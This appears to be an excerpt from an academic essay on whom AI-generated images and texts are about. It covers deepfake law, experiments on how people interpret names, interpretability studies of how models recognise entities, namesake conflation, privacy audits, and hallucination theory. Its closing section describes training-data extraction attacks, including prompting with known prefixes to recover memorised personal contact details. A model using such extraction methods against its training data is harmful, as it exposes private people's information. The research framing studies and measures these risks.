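| A synthetic face that matches a stranger by chance | Yes | No | No | By people who know the stranger |
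| A blend of two people | Perhaps of neither | Both | Both, if the user chose them | Perhaps of neither |

In the celebrity's case, the standards lead to different conclusions only when the likeness is bad. Kaplan would still count the failed picture as a picture of her. An intention theorist might agree, though Wollheim would require the intention to succeed.

The edited photograph of the nurse is of her by every standard until somebody changes the face. Suppose a user uploads her picture and has the model replace her head with a generic one but keep her body and the grey dog beside her. The head no longer resembles hers, though her colleagues might well recognise the dog. She is still the image's causal source, and Benn would say she may still have a claim.

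A user might obtain the third image on purpose, by describing a film star at length because the service refuses to draw named people. This is the pictorial version of "Marion Starlight", and leaving out the name changes very little. If the user had nobody in mind, as with the physicist, it matters whether the face would have come out differently without the star's photographs in the training data. Developers could in principle test this by training a second model without those photographs and comparing the results, but a viewer can't tell from the picture alone.

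The same comparison would help with the stranger if her photographs turned out to be in the training data after all. Image models sometimes reproduce a training picture almost exactly, and then the match is no accident. If the face would have come out the same without her, the picture seems to be of no one, as Kaplan says of the artist who combines common features. She is like the unknown detective whose life happens to match the Sherlock Holmes stories. But if the picture shows a shoplifter, neighbours who share it as a picture of her still accuse her falsely.

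Kaplan discusses a photograph, made using a split mirror, that combines one man's head with another man's body, and says it is of both men. A pornographic deepfake that puts an actress's face on a performer's body is the same type of picture. Benn's argument is about the actress, but its premises seem to give the performer a claim too, since the deepfake also uses her photograph.

A model can also merge two faces into one. Suppose it encodes each face as a list of numbers, a for the nurse and b for the solicitor, and generates a picture from

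z = (1 − t)a + tb

where t runs from 0 to 1. At 0 the picture comes entirely from the nurse and at 1 entirely from the solicitor. In between, it comes from both, though near either end one woman's part may be too small to count as significant. Recognition behaves differently. As t rises, friends of the nurse stop recognising her at some point and friends of the solicitor start recognising the solicitor, and there may be a stretch in the middle where nobody recognises anyone. The face there could even match a third woman, who had nothing to do with it.

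### Which theory the laws follow

The European Union's AI Act defines a deep fake as generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful to a person. Content can meet this definition without a causal connection to the person it resembles or an intention to portray anyone. Read literally, the definition covers a convincing image that resembles a stranger by chance, provided that resembling one existing person is enough. This breadth causes few problems, because the main duty attached to the definition is to disclose that the content is artificial, which one can do without knowing whom it resembles.

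*What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) points out that the definition relates to "manipulated" content, but photographs have never been objective records, so someone has to decide where permissible editing ends. Benn's example of Victorian retouchers also shows why this is hard to decide.

US law relies more on recognition. According to Benn, federal child pornography law has since 1996 covered created and doctored images of a child who is recognisable as an actual person by face, likeness or another distinguishing characteristic, such as a unique birthmark. Benn finds this narrow and subjective, because few birthmarks are unique and some features identify a person only to those who know them well.

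The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became US law in May 2025, uses similar language. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, and it covers a "digital forgery" of an identifiable individual, meaning someone who appears in the image and whose face, likeness or other distinguishing characteristic is displayed in connection with it. A reasonable person must also be unable to distinguish the forgery from an authentic depiction of that individual. An edited picture that leaves the nurse unrecognisable would probably fall outside this definition, even though it was made from her photograph. The chance double is a harder case, because the stranger's likeness is displayed, but it's doubtful whether she "appears" in a picture that has no connection to her. The statute doesn't explain what makes an image a "depiction of" someone, and philosophers disagree about this.

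The right of publicity, which protects people in many US states against commercial use of their identity, gives more weight to imitation. Kirkpatrick cites *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992), in which the singer Tom Waits won damages over a snack advertisement that used an imitator instead of a recording of his voice. Nothing in the advertisement would count as Waits's under a strict mechanical test, but the advertiser meant to evoke him and listeners recognised the voice. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 similarly protects a voice that is readily identifiable and attributable to a particular individual, whether it is the actual voice or a simulation.

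None of these tests depends on the causal history that Kaplan thought decisive. A practical reason is that a victim can show a court what an image looks like but usually can't show which photographs shaped it. People also lose their jobs because others recognise them in an image. A law that followed Kirkpatrick would have to depend on whether somebody used the person's features as raw material without permission. It would protect the nurse even when nobody could recognise her, and would give the stranger no claim against whoever generated an image that happened to look like her.

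## Experiments on how people decide whom a name refers to

The dental nurse loses a job over a false sentence only if the person hiring thinks it is about her. The harm depends on that reader's judgment, whichever theory of names is correct, and courts in defamation cases ask a similar question about a reasonable reader. Kripke expected his audience to agree that people who say "Gödel" are talking about Gödel even if Schmidt did the work. Since 2004, researchers have presented that story and others like it to several thousand people, many of whom disagree with Kripke.

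### The Gödel vignette

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, expected the answers to differ between cultures. Earlier psychological research had found that East Asians tend to classify things by similarity, while Westerners pay more attention to causes. Since Kripke's picture explains reference by causes and the description theory explains it by fit, the researchers predicted that East Asian students would give more descriptivist answers than Western students.

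The final sample consisted of 31 Western undergraduates at Rutgers University and 41 Chinese undergraduates at the University of Hong Kong. Each student read four short stories in English. In one, John learned at college that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and he has heard nothing else about Gödel. As in Kripke's story, Schmidt actually wrote the proof. Students had to say whom John is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel": (A) the man who actually made the discovery or (B) the man who took the credit for it. In a second story with the same structure, a Hong Kong pupil called Ivy knows Tsu Ch'ung Chih only as the astronomer who worked out the times of the solstices, a discovery that he in fact stole.

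Students scored one point for each B answer, the one that fits the causal-historical theory, so they could score 0, 1 or 2 on the pair. The Western students averaged 1.13 and the Chinese students 0.63, so about 57% and 32% of their answers were causal-historical. The gap is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect by the usual convention. Students within each group also disagreed a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.88 and 0.84, and more than two in five of the Western answers went against Kripke.

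The other two vignettes resembled the case of Jonah. In one, German pupils learn that Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. None of this happened. The legend grew out of the life of a gentle nobleman called Raditra, whose name changed along with the story. Students had to say whether a pupil who talks about Attila is talking about Raditra or about a fictional person. The two groups hardly differed on these two vignettes. They averaged 1.23 and 1.32 out of 2, which means that about 62% and 66% of their answers picked the real person.

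These vignettes most resemble the case of a chatbot's ten false sentences about Edith Marlowe. Machery and colleagues suggest that the vignettes may have been too long and complicated to give clear results, or that people are reluctant to conclude that a speaker is talking about nobody. If the second explanation is right, readers of a wholly false biography may also prefer to take it as being about a real person.

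### Opinions about names and the use of names

The philosopher Genoveva Martí objected that asking participants whom John is talking about invites them to give an opinion about reference. She argued that a theory of reference should instead account for how people use names, which they can do well even if their opinions about how names work are poor. *The Reference of Proper Names* (Devitt and Porot, 2018) describes her alternative, in which participants read that the fraud has come to light and that John exclaims that Gödel was a thief and a liar, then say what they think of his reaction. Someone who replies "John's right, Gödel was a thief" has used the name for the man who stole the proof, without expressing any view about reference.

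Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly De Blanc responded with a new experiment in India, Mongolia and France. They used Ivy's story and asked whether her statement "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer" is true or false. If the name refers to whoever made the discovery, the statement is true. About two thirds of the participants called it false. The old question, which asked whom Ivy is talking about, produced much the same pattern in all three countries. Machery, Olivola and De Blanc concluded that people's use of names varies as much as their opinions do. That would be a bigger problem for theories of reference than the 2004 result, because there would be no single practice for a theory to describe.

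Martí still objected that participants were reflecting on Ivy's use of the name instead of using it themselves. Devitt and Porot side with Machery here. Calling a sentence true is a way of asserting it, so anyone who answers "true" has in effect used the name for the real discoverer. A "false" answer is harder to interpret, because someone who couldn't work out whom Ivy meant might also give it. Devitt and Porot also noticed that the vignette was biased. Its narrator says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih did not really make the discovery, which would make no sense if the name just meant the person who made it.

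Devitt and Porot rewrote the story to avoid this and asked some of their American participants an open question, "What is your opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih?" Of the 20 people who answered, 19 gave an opinion that fitted the thief. In a second story, the famous feats in battle of Ambiorix, a leader in ancient Gaul, turn out to be legends. Participants wrote what Belgian history books should now say about him. Eight answers were discarded as unclear, and the other 14 all treated him as a real man.

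A descriptivist could reply that the participants had just read about the theft, so their own description of Tsu Ch'ung Chih may have been "the man who stole the discovery". Devitt and Porot therefore asked a new group what they would say about him to someone from Hong Kong, where people know only the false story. Most answers again fitted the thief (17 of 19 usable ones). The proportions are high, but the samples are very small, so with 19 out of 20, the true figure could plausibly be as low as 75%.

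The results also depend heavily on wording. When Devitt and Porot asked directly whom the name "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to, 53% of the answers in a pilot study were causal-historical. After two small changes to the text, that share rose to 80%. Some participants may misunderstand the question. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood asked 73 people how they had interpreted the original question about John, and 44 said they took it to be about whom John *thinks* he is talking about.

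### The pooled results

van Dongen, Colombo and colleagues (2020), in *Intuitions About the Reference of Proper Names*, combined the results of studies that had followed the 2004 design, with 4,691 participants in all. In studies that kept the original form of the Gödel vignettes, 55% of Western answers and 36% of East Asian answers were causal-historical. Where a study tested both groups, Westerners were 1.36 times as likely to give such an answer, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.20 to 1.54. The other vignettes, most of them like Jonah's case, showed no cultural difference.

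Results from individual studies varied widely around the average. Van Dongen and colleagues also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the result of the next study is likely to fall. Across all vignettes, the interval for causal-historical answers ran from 35% to 77% for Westerners and from 19% to 80% for East Asians. Differences in study design explained some of this spread, but no single feature explained it for both groups. When researchers made it clearer that they were asking whom John is actually talking about, the share of causal-historical answers rose to 66% among Westerners and 39% among East Asians.

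Answers to the Gödel question probably do differ between cultures, but the disagreement within each culture is at least as striking. Even with the clearer question, about a third of Westerners sided with the description theory.

### The same stories about tools and games

Experimenters had assumed that people who answer B are following a chain of uses. Toorman and Haukioja, in *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, tested this assumption by replacing the names with words for tools and games. In one vignette, students in Hong Kong hear of an instrument called a "magnometer" and believe only that it measures magnetic fields, but it actually measures the spectrum of light. Participants then judge whether it is true that people can use a magnometer to measure the spectrum of light.

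A word for a tool presumably applies to whatever does the job, so few people should say yes if the vignettes work as intended, but many did. In their main experiment, Toorman and Haukioja gave each of 1,193 British participants one vignette. The table shows the percentage of supposedly causal-historical answers among the 1,043 who passed an attention check. The dog race comes from a study by Li and colleagues.

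| Vignette | Personal or other proper name | Tool word | Game word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel, original question | 74 | 49 | 31 |
| Dog race | 75 | 61 | 71 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, descriptivists should say "true" | 95 | 67 | 61 |
| Tsu Ch'ung Chih, descriptivists should say "false" | 84 | 69 | 83 |
| Ambiorix, descriptivists should say "true" | 71 | 82 | 76 |
| Ambiorix, descriptivists should say "false" | 86 | 96 | 79 |

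Toorman and Haukioja suspect that many participants just repeat the narrator's statement that Gödel stole the proof, without thinking about reference at all. Or participants might have "the man who stole the proof" in mind as a description. In *Social facts, circularity and causal-historical connections in experimental semantics*, D'Agruma (2024) examines a related argument by Ding and Liu that researchers have counted some descriptivist answers as causal-historical.

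Most people seem to apply words for tools and games by what a tool does or how a game is played, not by following chains or by whether a new item is built like the first samples. In a further experiment, Toorman and Haukioja described a new device that measures magnetic fields in a different way, using helium, and 60% of participants counted it as a magnometer. For the other four words they tested, 78% to 98% of participants accepted a new item that fitted the description but had a different make-up.

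The Gödel vignette holds up better under this test than the others. Proper names got 25 percentage points more causal-historical answers than tool words and 43 more than game words, so people may well treat names differently, though 74% probably overstates how many follow the chain. The Ambiorix vignettes show no clear difference between names and other words. This limits what the experiments can show about Edith Marlowe, because Ambiorix is the case in which nearly everything people say about the bearer is false. Toorman and Haukioja did not repeat the open questions, which had produced the most one-sided results, but people answering those questions could also echo the narrator in their own words.

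### When a word changes what it refers to

Evans and Devitt held that a name can come to refer to something new without anyone intending it, as "Madagascar" did. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2021) tested this idea on the words "water" and "salt", with about 200 native English speakers for each word. They first trained participants to distinguish what is true from what a speaker believes. In the story about water, travellers in 1750 find themselves on another planet, where the ponds contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. One of them, Mary, points and says, "There is water in the pond." About 85% of participants judged this false.

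In one version, the travellers then live on the planet for 40 years, drinking the liquid, washing in it and calling it "water". In the other, they sleep for 40 years. Mary then repeats her sentence. In the first version, 32% of participants changed their verdict from false to true, compared with 2% in the second. For "salt", the figures were 47% and 9%. Years of use therefore had an effect beyond the passage of time, but most people still didn't accept that the word had changed its reference. In a follow-up, Koch and Wiegmann asked those who still judged the sentence false whether it would ever become true. Including those who said it would, 61% accepted a change at some point and 39% ruled it out.

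Participants' answers about truth and about reference were sometimes inconsistent. Roughly half said that when the travellers arrived, the word already referred, at least in part, to the new substance, although more than 80% had called Mary's sentence false. Koch and Wiegmann think that some people answered the question about reference by considering what Mary had in mind. Asking readers of a chatbot's answer "Is this sentence about her?" could cause the same confusion.

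These experiments count against Kripke's simplest picture but don't show whether Evans's or Devitt's theory is right. The travellers both get most of their information from the new liquid, the deciding factor for Evans, and apply the word to it every day, the deciding factor for Devitt. The earlier case of a thousand web pages that copy a false story about Edith Marlowe would distinguish the two theories, but it concerns a person's name, which may work differently from a word for a liquid.

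### Readers who have only the answer

Participants in all these experiments know more than someone reading a chatbot's answer. The narrator tells them which man did the work and which man stole it, and they only have to say which of the two someone is talking about. A dental practice that looks up Edith Marlowe doesn't know that the ten sentences are false. It has to decide whether the solicitor in the answer is the woman who applied for the job, and it will probably rely on her age, her town and how common her name is.

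The vignettes also leave out namesakes. Schmidt is not called Gödel, so participants must choose between the man who has the name and the man who fits the description. The nurse and the solicitor are both called Edith Marlowe, and chains of use lead to both of them, so someone who always follows the chain in the Gödel case could still take the answer to be about either woman. A preference for descriptions does not settle it either, because the reader may know very little about the applicant.

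Still, the experiments suggest that the chatbot's answer can hurt the nurse even if nothing in it fits her. In nearly every Western sample, at least half of participants' answers treated the name as still referring to its original bearer after the story had shown that the best-known claim about that person was false. Even if some of those participants were only repeating the narrator, a reader can also harm the nurse by repeating what a chatbot says about "Edith Marlowe".

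No published study seems to have tested language models on these vignettes. The results of such a study would be hard to interpret, because the models' training data presumably includes the Gödel story and decades of argument about it.

Martí's suggestion points to a more useful experiment on readers. Researchers could give people the ten sentences and a job application from an Edith Marlowe, and ask whether they would interview her. Some participants would see the user's question and the answer, while others would see only the answer. The application could match the answer in several details or only in the name. The difference in interview rates would show how much each detail matters, without asking anyone for an opinion about reference.

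## Experiments on how models tell one person from another

Several women are named Edith Marlowe, so a reader who sees ten sentences that a model generated from that name has to work out which woman they describe. Since 2024, researchers have traced some of the steps in the computations that produce such sentences, and others have measured how often the claims fit the right person.

### From a name to an answer

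A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer, every token has a state, a long list of numbers, and components called attention heads copy information from one token's state to another's. Most full names take up several tokens, which the model has to combine. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found in *Do I Know This Entity?* that early attention heads in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, merge a name into the state of its last token. Later heads extract attributes from that state, such as a basketball player's birthplace, and move them to the end of the prompt, where the model computes the next word.

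A separate signal marks whether the name is familiar. To find it, Ferrando and colleagues asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a subject as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and they dropped the rest. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few fixed patterns from a large dictionary. For each pattern d, they calculated

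separation = (share of known subjects on which d is active) − (share of unknown subjects on which d is active)

A few patterns were active almost only on known subjects, and a few others almost only on unknown ones. The most general of these worked for players, films, cities and songs. The known-subject pattern was active on "Michael Jordan", and the unknown-subject pattern was active on "Michael Joordan".

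The researchers then switched these signals by hand, by adding a multiple of a pattern to the state of the name's last token:

new state = old state + α × d

The smaller Gemma 2 chat model normally declined some of 100 questions about unknown subjects. With the unknown-subject pattern added, it declined nearly all of them, as well as a question about a famous player. Removing that pattern from the model's weights made refusals much rarer. The unaltered model declined a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers added the known-subject pattern. The unknown-subject pattern also made later attention heads attend less to the name, which may be how it stops the model from retrieving the subject's attributes. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma 2 and in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

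*Tracing the Thoughts* describes a similar arrangement in another company's model.

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, published by Anthropic in 2025, describes a test of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku using the name Michael Batkin, about whom the model had no information. Without the chat format, the model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "pickleball". In the chat format, it apologised and said it had no record of a sports figure with that name. Signals that lead to such apologies seem to be active by default whenever a user asks something, and the signals for a familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them.

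When the researchers switched on the familiar-name signals for Batkin, the model named sports more or less at random, including chess. When they suppressed those signals for Jordan, the model sometimes produced words like "Hypothetical" instead of "Basketball". But switching on the unfamiliar-name signals did not make it decline the question about Jordan. The researchers had to push the signals well beyond their normal strength to get interesting effects, so they had probably found only part of the mechanism.

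A model may recognize a name but not have the particular fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he did not write. Some familiar-name signals were weakly active, and the model declined to answer once the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, it declined without this suppression. People with a modest reputation may therefore be more exposed to this kind of error than people with none. Namesakes of celebrities may also be exposed. The name of a dental nurse called Michael Jordan would presumably activate the same signal as the basketball player's, even if the training data contained nothing about the nurse.

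All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments on a model if its developer keeps its internal states private. For newer models, most of the evidence here comes from their answers.

### One biography, several people

Checking each claim in an answer separately can miss that the claims are about different people. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a biography of Dick Hanley written by Llama 2, an older Meta model. The biography combines the birth year of a swimmer with that name, 1936, and the death year of a man in American football with the same name, 1970. FActScore, a measure of factual accuracy, splits a text into short claims and calculates the percentage supported by a source such as Wikipedia. The biography scores 100%, although no Dick Hanley had that life.

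Their own measure, D-FActScore, adds two steps. It first groups the claims that a reader with no other knowledge would take to be about the same individual. Then it matches each group to the one real person who fits it best, and counts a claim as correct only if that person's page supports it:

D-FActScore = (claims supported by the page of their group's person) ÷ (all claims)

Chiang and Lee tested models on 500 names from Wikipedia, where each name belongs to an average of 4.6 people. For each name, they retrieved five passages and told the model to write a biography from them. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

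| Model | FActScore (%) | D-FActScore (%) | Individuals a reader would see | Real people the claims came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3 | 92.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama 2 typically combined facts about different people with the same name into what looked like a biography of one person. The prompt included page titles, some of which distinguished these people, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)". A version five times as large did hardly any better on an automatic form of the test (86.4% against 86.0%). ChatGPT usually wrote a separate biography for each person. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how often current models mix people up.

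D-FActScore works much like the cluster theory of names, since it matches a group of claims to whoever fits them best. The answer constructed earlier had two claims true of the nurse, seven true of the solicitor and one true of nobody. With full records for both women, FActScore would give it 90%, while D-FActScore would match all ten claims to the solicitor and give it 70%. But the user asked about the nurse, and the answer scores only 20% against her record. For a question about a particular person, it would be better to fix that person in advance and check every claim against their record.

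That is hard to do for private people, who have no Wikipedia page. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) takes this approach for one person, comparing scenes in a model-written autobiography with an independent collection of documents about that person. Few people have such a collection, and fewer would want to give it to researchers.

### Names that models do not treat as names

Sometimes a model does not recognise that a name belongs to a person. Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from the name of a place, organisation, syndrome, mineral or bacterium. For example, the surname Adomite resembles the mineral name adamite. They put each name into five short texts where it could refer to either a person or a thing, and asked 12 models to pick out personal details, as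 a program would before removing them.

GPT-5 found 97% of a control set of popular American first names, but only 72% of the ambiguous names and 12% of those resembling minerals. GPT-5-mini did better, finding 86% of the ambiguous names and 58% of the mineral-like ones. Human volunteers also had difficulty. Shown some of the names that models often missed, they recognized only 66% of them as people. Since Pham and colleagues designed the texts to be ambiguous, failures are presumably rarer in ordinary writing.

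They also tested the prompts behind Clio, Anthropic's system for summarising users' conversations without personal details. About 4% of its summaries contained the ambiguous name. The figure rose to 18% when the user had asked the chatbot, not Clio, to keep the name intact. The same request made no difference for popular names.

On the chain picture, none of this changes whom a text is about. If a colleague writes "Marlowe was lovely in the spring" and means the nurse, the sentence is about her even if a program classifies the name as Marlow, the town on the Thames. But a system that protects people by detecting and removing their names would then leave hers in.

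### What models associate with ordinary people's names

A model can give a correct answer about a private person without having any information about them. It may correctly say that Edith Marlowe is a woman because most Ediths are women. Audits therefore need a way to separate what a model associates with one name from what it would say about anyone with a similar name.

Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, proposed a score for this. In simplified form, let p(name) be the probability that a model gives to a claim about the named person, and p(anyone) the probability it gives to the same claim about "this person". Then

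score = ln[p(name) ÷ p(anyone)] − α × (average of ln[p(similar name) ÷ p(anyone)] over similar names)

where α sets how much the similar names count. Suppose a model gives "lives in Leeds" a probability of 1% for "this person" and 4% for "Edith Marlowe". The first term is ln 4, or about 1.39. If similar names also get 4% and α is 1, the second term is 1.39 as well and the score is zero, so the model has only responded to an English-sounding name. In tests on 200 people and 15 models, Staufer found that learned associations increased with a person's presence on the web and with the size of the model. The score can't separate two women who are both called Edith Marlowe, because it depends on the name alone.

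Staufer and Morehouse (2026), in *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, adapted the method for commercial models and built a tool that lets people check their own names. In a further report on the same research, *Human-Centred LLM Privacy Audits*, Staufer, Morehouse and colleagues (2026) compared 100 famous people with 100 made-up names on eight models, including GPT-5 and Grok-3. The models' answers converged more strongly on particular values for the famous people. For made-up names, most models gave standard guesses, such as "+1" for a phone number or "ambidextrous" for handedness, sometimes with high confidence. The prompts asked the models to complete a word, which left them little room to decline to answer.

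In two further studies, 303 adults from 19 EU countries tried the tool on themselves with GPT-4o. Of the 50 attributes they could test, the model got 11 right at least 60% of the time, including sex or gender (94%), sexual orientation (83%), native language (78%) and eye colour (74%). Average accuracy across all the attributes that participants chose to test was 45%. Accuracy was 50% for participants who thought their name revealed their national or cultural background and 28% for the others, which suggests that the model inferred many of the correct answers from the name.

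Staufer and colleagues argue that guessing the most common value can't fully explain the model's accuracy, because it also did well on less common traits such as blue eyes. The tool's design weakens this argument. It gives the model unfinished sentences to repair, with endings that include the first two letters of the true answer along with 20 random letter pairs. For a participant with blue eyes, the endings therefore always included "bl" but would rarely have included "br", for brown, by chance. Accuracy might be lower if people asked a chatbot about themselves.

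The researchers stress that an output alone doesn't show whether the model memorised a record, inferred the attribute from cues, combined scattered details or guessed from the general population. A famous person's correct full date of birth is an exception, since a random guess would be right less than once in 35,000 times. But nobody can tell from the answer how the model arrived at an ordinary person's eye colour. Adding a detail such as a home town to the prompt would help single out the right person when a name is common, but it would also give the model a new stereotype to guess from.

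*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) tested models with invented profiles of public figures and reports that prominent names can also bias their judgements about a text. Its control names belonged to nobody notable, but the paper acknowledges that some may match those of private individuals. The same is probably true of the made-up names in other audits, so a "non-existent" person in an experiment may have several real namesakes.

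### Facts that appear only once

Audits measure errors after the fact, but for one kind of claim there is also a mathematical argument about how many errors to expect. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

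Birthdays are arbitrary facts because nothing else about a person reveals them. If a model's training data never states someone's birthday, the model can only guess, and it will be right about once in 365 times. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often this happens using an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the observations in a sample are of things that appear in it exactly once, the chance that the next observation will be of something new is also about 20%.

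Suppose the training data contain 100 million birthday statements, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Out of 1,000 further statements of the same kind, about 200 will concern people whose birthday is not in the data. A model that produces dates for those people as often as the training texts do will get about 200 ÷ 365, or 0.5, of them right by luck. About 199 will be wrong, which is nearly 20% of the 1,000.

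The formal result has some correction terms. Let s be the share of statements whose fact appears once, N the number of statements, and δ a measure of how badly calibrated the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. Under the assumptions of the theorem, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

With s at 0.2, N at 100 million and δ at zero, this gives 0.2 − 0.005 − 0.015, or about 18%. With only a million statements, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%. So the rule that the error rate is at least 20% when 20% of facts are seen once is only approximately true, and only for large amounts of data.

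The theorem uses the people who appear once in the training data to estimate how many others are missing, and the unavoidable errors are about the missing people, not those who appear once. If training also fails to retain facts that appear only once, as Rhee suggests, there will be more errors. The argument assumes that every statement in the training data is true, so a model can make a false claim about someone without a false source.

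An earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), gave a version of the result that did not include prompts or the option of saying "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) restates that paper's conclusion as a rule that, under certain assumptions about how facts are distributed, a calibrated model's hallucination rate is roughly the probability of meeting an unseen fact.

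These limits apply to base models, which have had only the initial training on text. A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is badly calibrated. Later training can move a model toward that response, and Claude 3.5 Haiku's two responses about Michael Batkin, one giving pickleball and the other an apology, show the difference. Kalai and colleagues think that guessing persists because most tests reward it. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. They propose penalizing wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses nine points and a right one gains one, answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%, and the chance for a blind guess at a birthday is far lower.

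The result means that a model can produce the dental nurse's birthday only by luck unless a document or the user supplies it, because she isn't in the training data. Her sex is much easier to guess, so an audit can find high accuracy on some attributes even if the model has learned nothing about her.

### Descriptions, labels and causes

These experiments give some support to Wheeler's claim that models treat names as descriptions. The later attention heads extract a set of attributes from a name, and the model learned to associate those attributes with the name from the words around it in many texts, regardless of whom the writers had in mind. This fits Koch's version of Evans's dossier, which consists of statistics about neighbouring words.

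The familiarity signal fits the cluster theory less well. The same pattern is active for a basketball player, a song and a city, so it can't describe any of them or help to single one out. Karpathy's name was familiar to the model, but the claim about him was true of other people. The model is more like someone who has heard of Feynman and credits him with the wrong discovery than someone who uses "Feynman" to mean whoever made that discovery.

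A label tied to one source would keep the facts about two Edith Marlowes apart even if their careers were similar. There is little evidence of such separation so far. Llama 2 merged namesakes even when given distinguishing titles, and ChatGPT usually separated them but could use the titles to do so. Researchers could test for separation directly by mentioning each of two namesakes in a different context, comparing the model's internal states at the name's last token, and checking whether each state leads only to the right person's attributes. A positive result would support Rhee's idea of referential profiles. Until then, a model's information about namesakes is probably best described as a set of associations with a spelling, from which the model selects according to context.

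Externalists hold that reference depends partly on facts outside the speaker, such as the history of a word. If they are right, even a complete map of these associations would not be enough to determine whom a name refers to. On Koch's account, two users who ask the same question about different Edith Marlowes can get the same ten sentences, and each answer is about the woman its user meant. Yet if the program makes the same random choices, every number inside the model is the same in both runs. A descriptivist who takes the descriptions from the model's associations would have to say that both answers are about the same person, or about nobody, which neither user would easily accept.

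Experiments on a model's internals can still establish part of a claim's history. By changing the prompt or suppressing a signal, researchers can find out whether the claim depended on the user's words, a retrieved page or an association from training. On Evans's theory, this matters for deciding who the dominant source is. But if the claim came from training, the rest of its history goes back through the training texts to their writers and the people they wrote about, and researchers can't recover that from the model's numbers alone.

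## Extraction studies and the question of data about a person

Researchers can sometimes trace a generated sentence to its source without looking inside the model, because some outputs match the training data almost word for word. If the source was about Edith Marlowe, the copy presumably is too. European data protection law raises a similar question because it covers information that "relates to" an identifiable person. Regulators disagree about whether a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can contain such information.

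### How researchers measure memorization

Loosely speaking, a model has memorized a text if it gives that text an unusually high probability because the text was in its training data. Extraction means getting the model to output the text. The usual test, as *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes it, takes 100 tokens of known training text and uses the first 50 as the prompt. The test succeeds if the model outputs the other 50 exactly.

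Only someone who has the training text can run this test. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, therefore distinguish discoverable memorization, the training text a model will output when researchers prompt it with other training text, from extractable memorization, the part an outsider could recover efficiently. Extractable memorization matters more for keeping the nurse's address from strangers, but a former colleague who remembers half of her staff directory entry could use that half to prompt the model for the rest.

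A match does not prove memorization, because some text is easy to predict or to elicit with the right prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tried a procedure that searches for a short prompt to produce a chosen sentence. It made Llama 2 output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also worked for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The procedure therefore can't show that the model memorized Gretzky's line, though it may well have.

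Their solution is to compare each passage with N similar ones that the model has never seen, such as Wikipedia entries written after its training. Each passage gets a score, normally the probability that the model will generate it. Then

p = (1 + number of unseen passages that score at least as high) ÷ (N + 1)

If none of 999 unseen passages scores as high as the tested passage, p is 0.001, and predictability is a poor explanation for the score. A large p doesn't rule out memorization, since another prompt might still make the model reproduce the passage.

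The comparison matters most for short strings. OLMo 2, whose training data are public, correctly produced the last ten tokens of 7.5% of Wikipedia passages from its training data and about 1.8% of passages that were not in it. Many facts about a person take up no more than ten tokens. A model could easily produce "a dental nurse who lives in Leeds" without any text about Edith Marlowe in its training data. Her phone number is just as short, but nobody could predict it, so a correct one would be good evidence that it was in the training data.

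### From GPT-2 to newer models

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) studied GPT-2, an early OpenAI model trained on public web pages. They generated a very large number of texts and looked for those to which GPT-2 assigned a much higher probability than another measure would suggest, such as a smaller model's probability or the text's size after ordinary file compression. They picked 1,800 candidates and checked them against the training data with OpenAI's help. GPT-2 had memorized 604 of them, about a third. With the best selection method, 67% of the candidates were memorized.

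Of the 604, 46 contained the names of individuals outside the news and 32 contained contact details, half of them for private individuals and half for businesses. One output gave a person's name, e-mail address, phone number, fax number and postal address, all correct. That person had put these details online as the contact for a software project, but the model could now give them to someone who had asked about something else.

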